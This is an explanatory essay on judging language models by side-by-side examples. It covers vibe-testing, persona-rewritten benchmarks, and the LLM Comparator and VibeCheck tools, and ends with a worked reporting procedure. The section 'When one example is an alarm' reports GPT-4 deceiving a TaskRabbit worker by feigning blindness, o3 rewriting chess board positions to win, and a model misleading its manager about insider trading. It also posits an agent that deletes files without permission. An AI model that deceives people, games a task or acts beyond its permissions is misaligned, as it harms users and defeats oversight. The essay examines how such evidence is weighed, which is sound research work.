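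Reading BlenderBot's conversations also exposed faults that did not show up in its preference test, such as stock phrases. The researchers trained a version to repeat these phrases less, which cut its use of "Do you have" by almost half. Judges in the preference test found this version about as engaging as the original, or slightly less so. The researchers thought the conversations were too short for the repetition to bother anyone. The researchers could also easily get the model to make factual errors when they chose the subject, but crowdworkers rarely ran into these errors in their small talk.

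Some commentators on GPT-4.5 argued that a lack of striking examples was also evidence. One wrote that when GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, users easily found cases where the new model behaved obviously differently, including puzzles that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 solved. The pairs in Karpathy's poll looked much alike, with both responses often bad in the same way, and people who preferred GPT-4.5 had to appeal to taste.

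If two models are three standard deviations apart, the better one wins 98% of fair single-pair comparisons, and people can see the difference without a statistical test. If many enthusiasts look for clear wins and mostly find close calls, a gap that large is unlikely on the kinds of prompts they tried.

Another commentator replied that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which was already well ahead of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Examples of GPT-4.5 clearly beating the original should have been easy to find. If so, the lack of obvious examples doesn't show that progress had slowed, because a large improvement spread over several releases may not produce a striking side-by-side example at any one of them.

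### Vibe-testing and "better for whom?"

Itzhak and colleagues use the term "vibe-testing" for informal evaluation in which people choose both the prompts and the standards for judging the replies. In their survey, 92% of respondents said they judged replies by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the reply fitted their work. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

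The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads, and ten blog posts and news articles. They extracted examples with the help of two language models, which they chose by vibe-testing. They used the examples to list what people vary in their prompts, such as the amount of background, and what they look for in replies, such as clarity or consistency between runs. They picked the comparisons for variety, so the collection can't show how common each habit is.

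In the automated version of the process, a language model turns a short description of a user into a list of preferences. This list guides both the rewriting of benchmark problems and the LLM judges. One original problem is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, the user explains that they are learning Python for a statistics course and asks for a simple function with an explanation before each block of code. In the advanced developer's version, the user asks for the code and a very brief note.

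As described earlier, rewriting the problems for the beginner reversed the judges' preference between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1. According to the judges, a beginner who pastes in a bare exercise should choose GPT-OSS-20B, and one who explains their situation should choose GPT-5.1. A reviewer therefore needs to know how beginners write prompts before calling either model "better for beginners."

The judges were mostly choosing between two ways of presenting working code. When the researchers counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, 94% of the beginner's comparisons on the original problems were ties.

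The size of the change depended on how the researchers ran the test:

| Test for the beginner's profile | GPT-5.1's win rate, original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 3% | 77% |
| Adding only one to three words, such as "simple" | 3% | 16% |
| Leaving out judges that were also contestants | 7% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B rewrites the problems, and GPT-5.1 is not a judge | 4% | 40% |

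In the last row, GPT-5.1's result improved a lot, but it still lost. There is therefore stronger evidence that the change favors GPT-5.1 than that it reverses which model wins.

Six graduate students judged 32 pairs from other model match-ups, imagining themselves as the user, but their judgments could not settle the matter. On the original problems, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89% of the time. On the rewritten problems, which made up only eight of the pairs, agreement fell to 40% among the students and 50% with the LLM judges. Several students said they had skimmed the longest responses.

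A real beginner might judge differently from a graduate student or a language model. The experiment also compared only single replies, so it could not show which model better answers a confused beginner's follow-up question.

### When one example is an alarm

Researchers who study AI safety also disagree about how much a single example proves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. It concludes that some of the most widely discussed evidence is anecdotal.

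One example comes from the report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. It deceived the worker by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which GPT-4 could not do. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

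If the account is accurate, it shows that GPT-4 could produce a lie that helped with its task. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would have made the plan by itself, or how often it would lie.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But nobody had worked out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

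They recommend publishing examples with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They accept the claim that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in a chess experiment, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 tried to in 8%.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that one case is not enough evidence, even when the possible harm is serious. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. Nobody can tell from that one call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. They also warn that researchers who accept weaker evidence because the stakes are high risk confirmation bias and groupthink.

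I think a single example can't show that a behaviour is common, but it may be a good reason to investigate. If an investigation costs £10,000 and the failure would cost £10 million, investigating is worthwhile whenever it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the failure, even if no one believes that the behaviour is common.

Waiting to measure how often a failure happens could take too long. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files without permission once in every 100,000 tasks. If people give it a million tasks a day, this will happen about ten times a day. A tester would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without an unauthorized deletion to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

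A single example can show that a behaviour is possible, but only if the example is genuine. To check this, investigators need the full transcript, including the system prompt, and a record of everything people did to help produce the behaviour. They should also rerun the same setup, although a rare failure may not reappear. "Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure" describes an experiment in which a model misled its manager about insider trading in a simulated company. The paper calls this single example "an existence proof" and does not aim to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

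### Tools for reading many pairs

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Google's developers used to study the results of automated judging. Before it existed, the developers usually put the responses in a spreadsheet and read a random handful, or the ones with the most extreme scores. The tool keeps the individual pairs in a table and adds charts that break down the results by type of prompt, group the reasons the LLM judge gave, and list phrases that one model uses much more than the other. In one example, "Here's an example" appeared 150 times in one model's responses and three times in the other's. More than 400 people used the tool in its first three months.

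Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use LLM Comparator, a tool for analyzing side-by-side evaluations. One employee started with comparisons that their own model had lost and noticed a case where it gave only code, while the older model also explained the code. The employee then filtered the table for coding prompts, found several similar cases, and saw that the judge model's written reasons often cited the older model's clear explanations. This is a good way to find a pattern, but it isn't an independent test, because the supporting cases came from the same results that suggested the pattern. Another employee hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them, which is a simple way to check whether the judge can be trusted.

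VibeCheck automates more of the search. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, had GPT-4o read small batches of pairs and propose traits on which the models differed, such as formal or friendly. Two LLM judges then scored other pairs for each trait, giving 1 if model A's response had more of it, −1 if model B's did, and 0 if they were similar. The average over all the pairs,

$$\text{separation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

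shows how consistently the trait distinguishes the models. If A is friendlier in 50% of pairs, B in 20%, and they are equal in the rest, the score is 0.30. VibeCheck discards traits that barely separate the models or on which the two judges disagree too often. It then looks for new traits in the pairs that the existing ones fail to tell apart.

On old Chatbot Arena conversations, the traits identified which response came from Llama 3 70B and which from a rival (GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus) with 80% accuracy. They predicted which response people preferred with only 61% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Knowing how two models differ therefore helps only modestly to predict which one people will like. The link between traits and preference also depends on the task. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) reports that humour and detailed explanations were associated with higher preference on writing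 tasks and lower preference on science and mathematics tasks.

These tools can miss differences that matter. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts.

Rare differences are hard to find. Kempf and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version they had trained on risky financial advice. Their method detected the retrained model's harmful advice, but this difference appeared in only 17 of the 500 test pairs (3.4%). The method missed the habit of a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. That assumption never appeared in the model's replies to their prompts, few of which gave it any reason to mention the user's gender. Someone who suspected such a habit could write prompts to bring it out, and one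 clear example would then prove that it existed.

### A worked reporting procedure

An author can print examples and still give readers a fair idea of how two models compare. Suppose the university from the earlier example wants to publish a comparison for its statistics students. Before running either model, it draws 200 questions at random from last year's help requests and removes personal details. It publishes the questions, the model versions and settings, and the rule for ties. It also names a future lottery draw whose numbers it will use to choose the examples in the report.

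The university then collects five responses to each question from each model and keeps all 2,000. It pairs the two models' responses to each question in order and has students judge the 1,000 pairs without knowing which model wrote which response. This gives a less precise win rate than one pair from each of 1,000 different questions would, but readers can see whether a displayed response is typical for its question.

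Suppose the students prefer model A in 500 pairs and model B in 340, with 160 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 58%. The five pairs for each question aren't independent, so the university averages their scores and treats the 200 averages as its data. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate is 54% to 62%.

The report has room for six pairs. The university uses the lottery numbers as the starting value, or seed, for a random number generator, so anyone who repeats the draw gets the same picks. It draws three pairs from A's wins, two from A's losses and one from the ties, which is close to the real proportions. If it drew all six from the whole set instead, the sample would include no losses for A about 8% of the time.

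When a lottery draw sets the random seed, naming the draw in advance matters because an author who chooses the seed after seeing the results can keep trying new ones. If A won half the pairs in the whole set, about one seed in 64 would give a sample of six pairs that A won.

The caption could read:

> Students preferred A in 50% of 1,000 blind comparisons and B in 34%, with 16% ties. A's win rate was 58% (95% interval 54% to 62%). We drew these six pairs at random, and they include three wins for A, two losses and one tie. All 200 questions came from undergraduates at one university.

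The last sentence follows a checklist in which Itzhak and colleagues ask testers to describe important settings that their tasks don't represent. OpenAI could have written a similar caption for GPT-4.5's reply about a failed test, using its own figure of 57% for everyday queries.

The university also releases every question, response and judgement, so readers can repeat the draw, use a different judge, or look only at questions about regression. If the university adds a hand-picked pair, it should label the pair as hand-picked and count how often each model shows the behaviour the pair illustrates. For example, it might note in the label that A asked what the student had already tried in 31% of its replies, and B in 9%.

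A reviewer with only an afternoon can do a smaller version by fixing 20 prompts in advance, running each model once on each prompt, and publishing all 20 pairs. Publishing every pair removes the need for a random seed to select examples, but the caption should still give the margin of error, about 22 percentage points.
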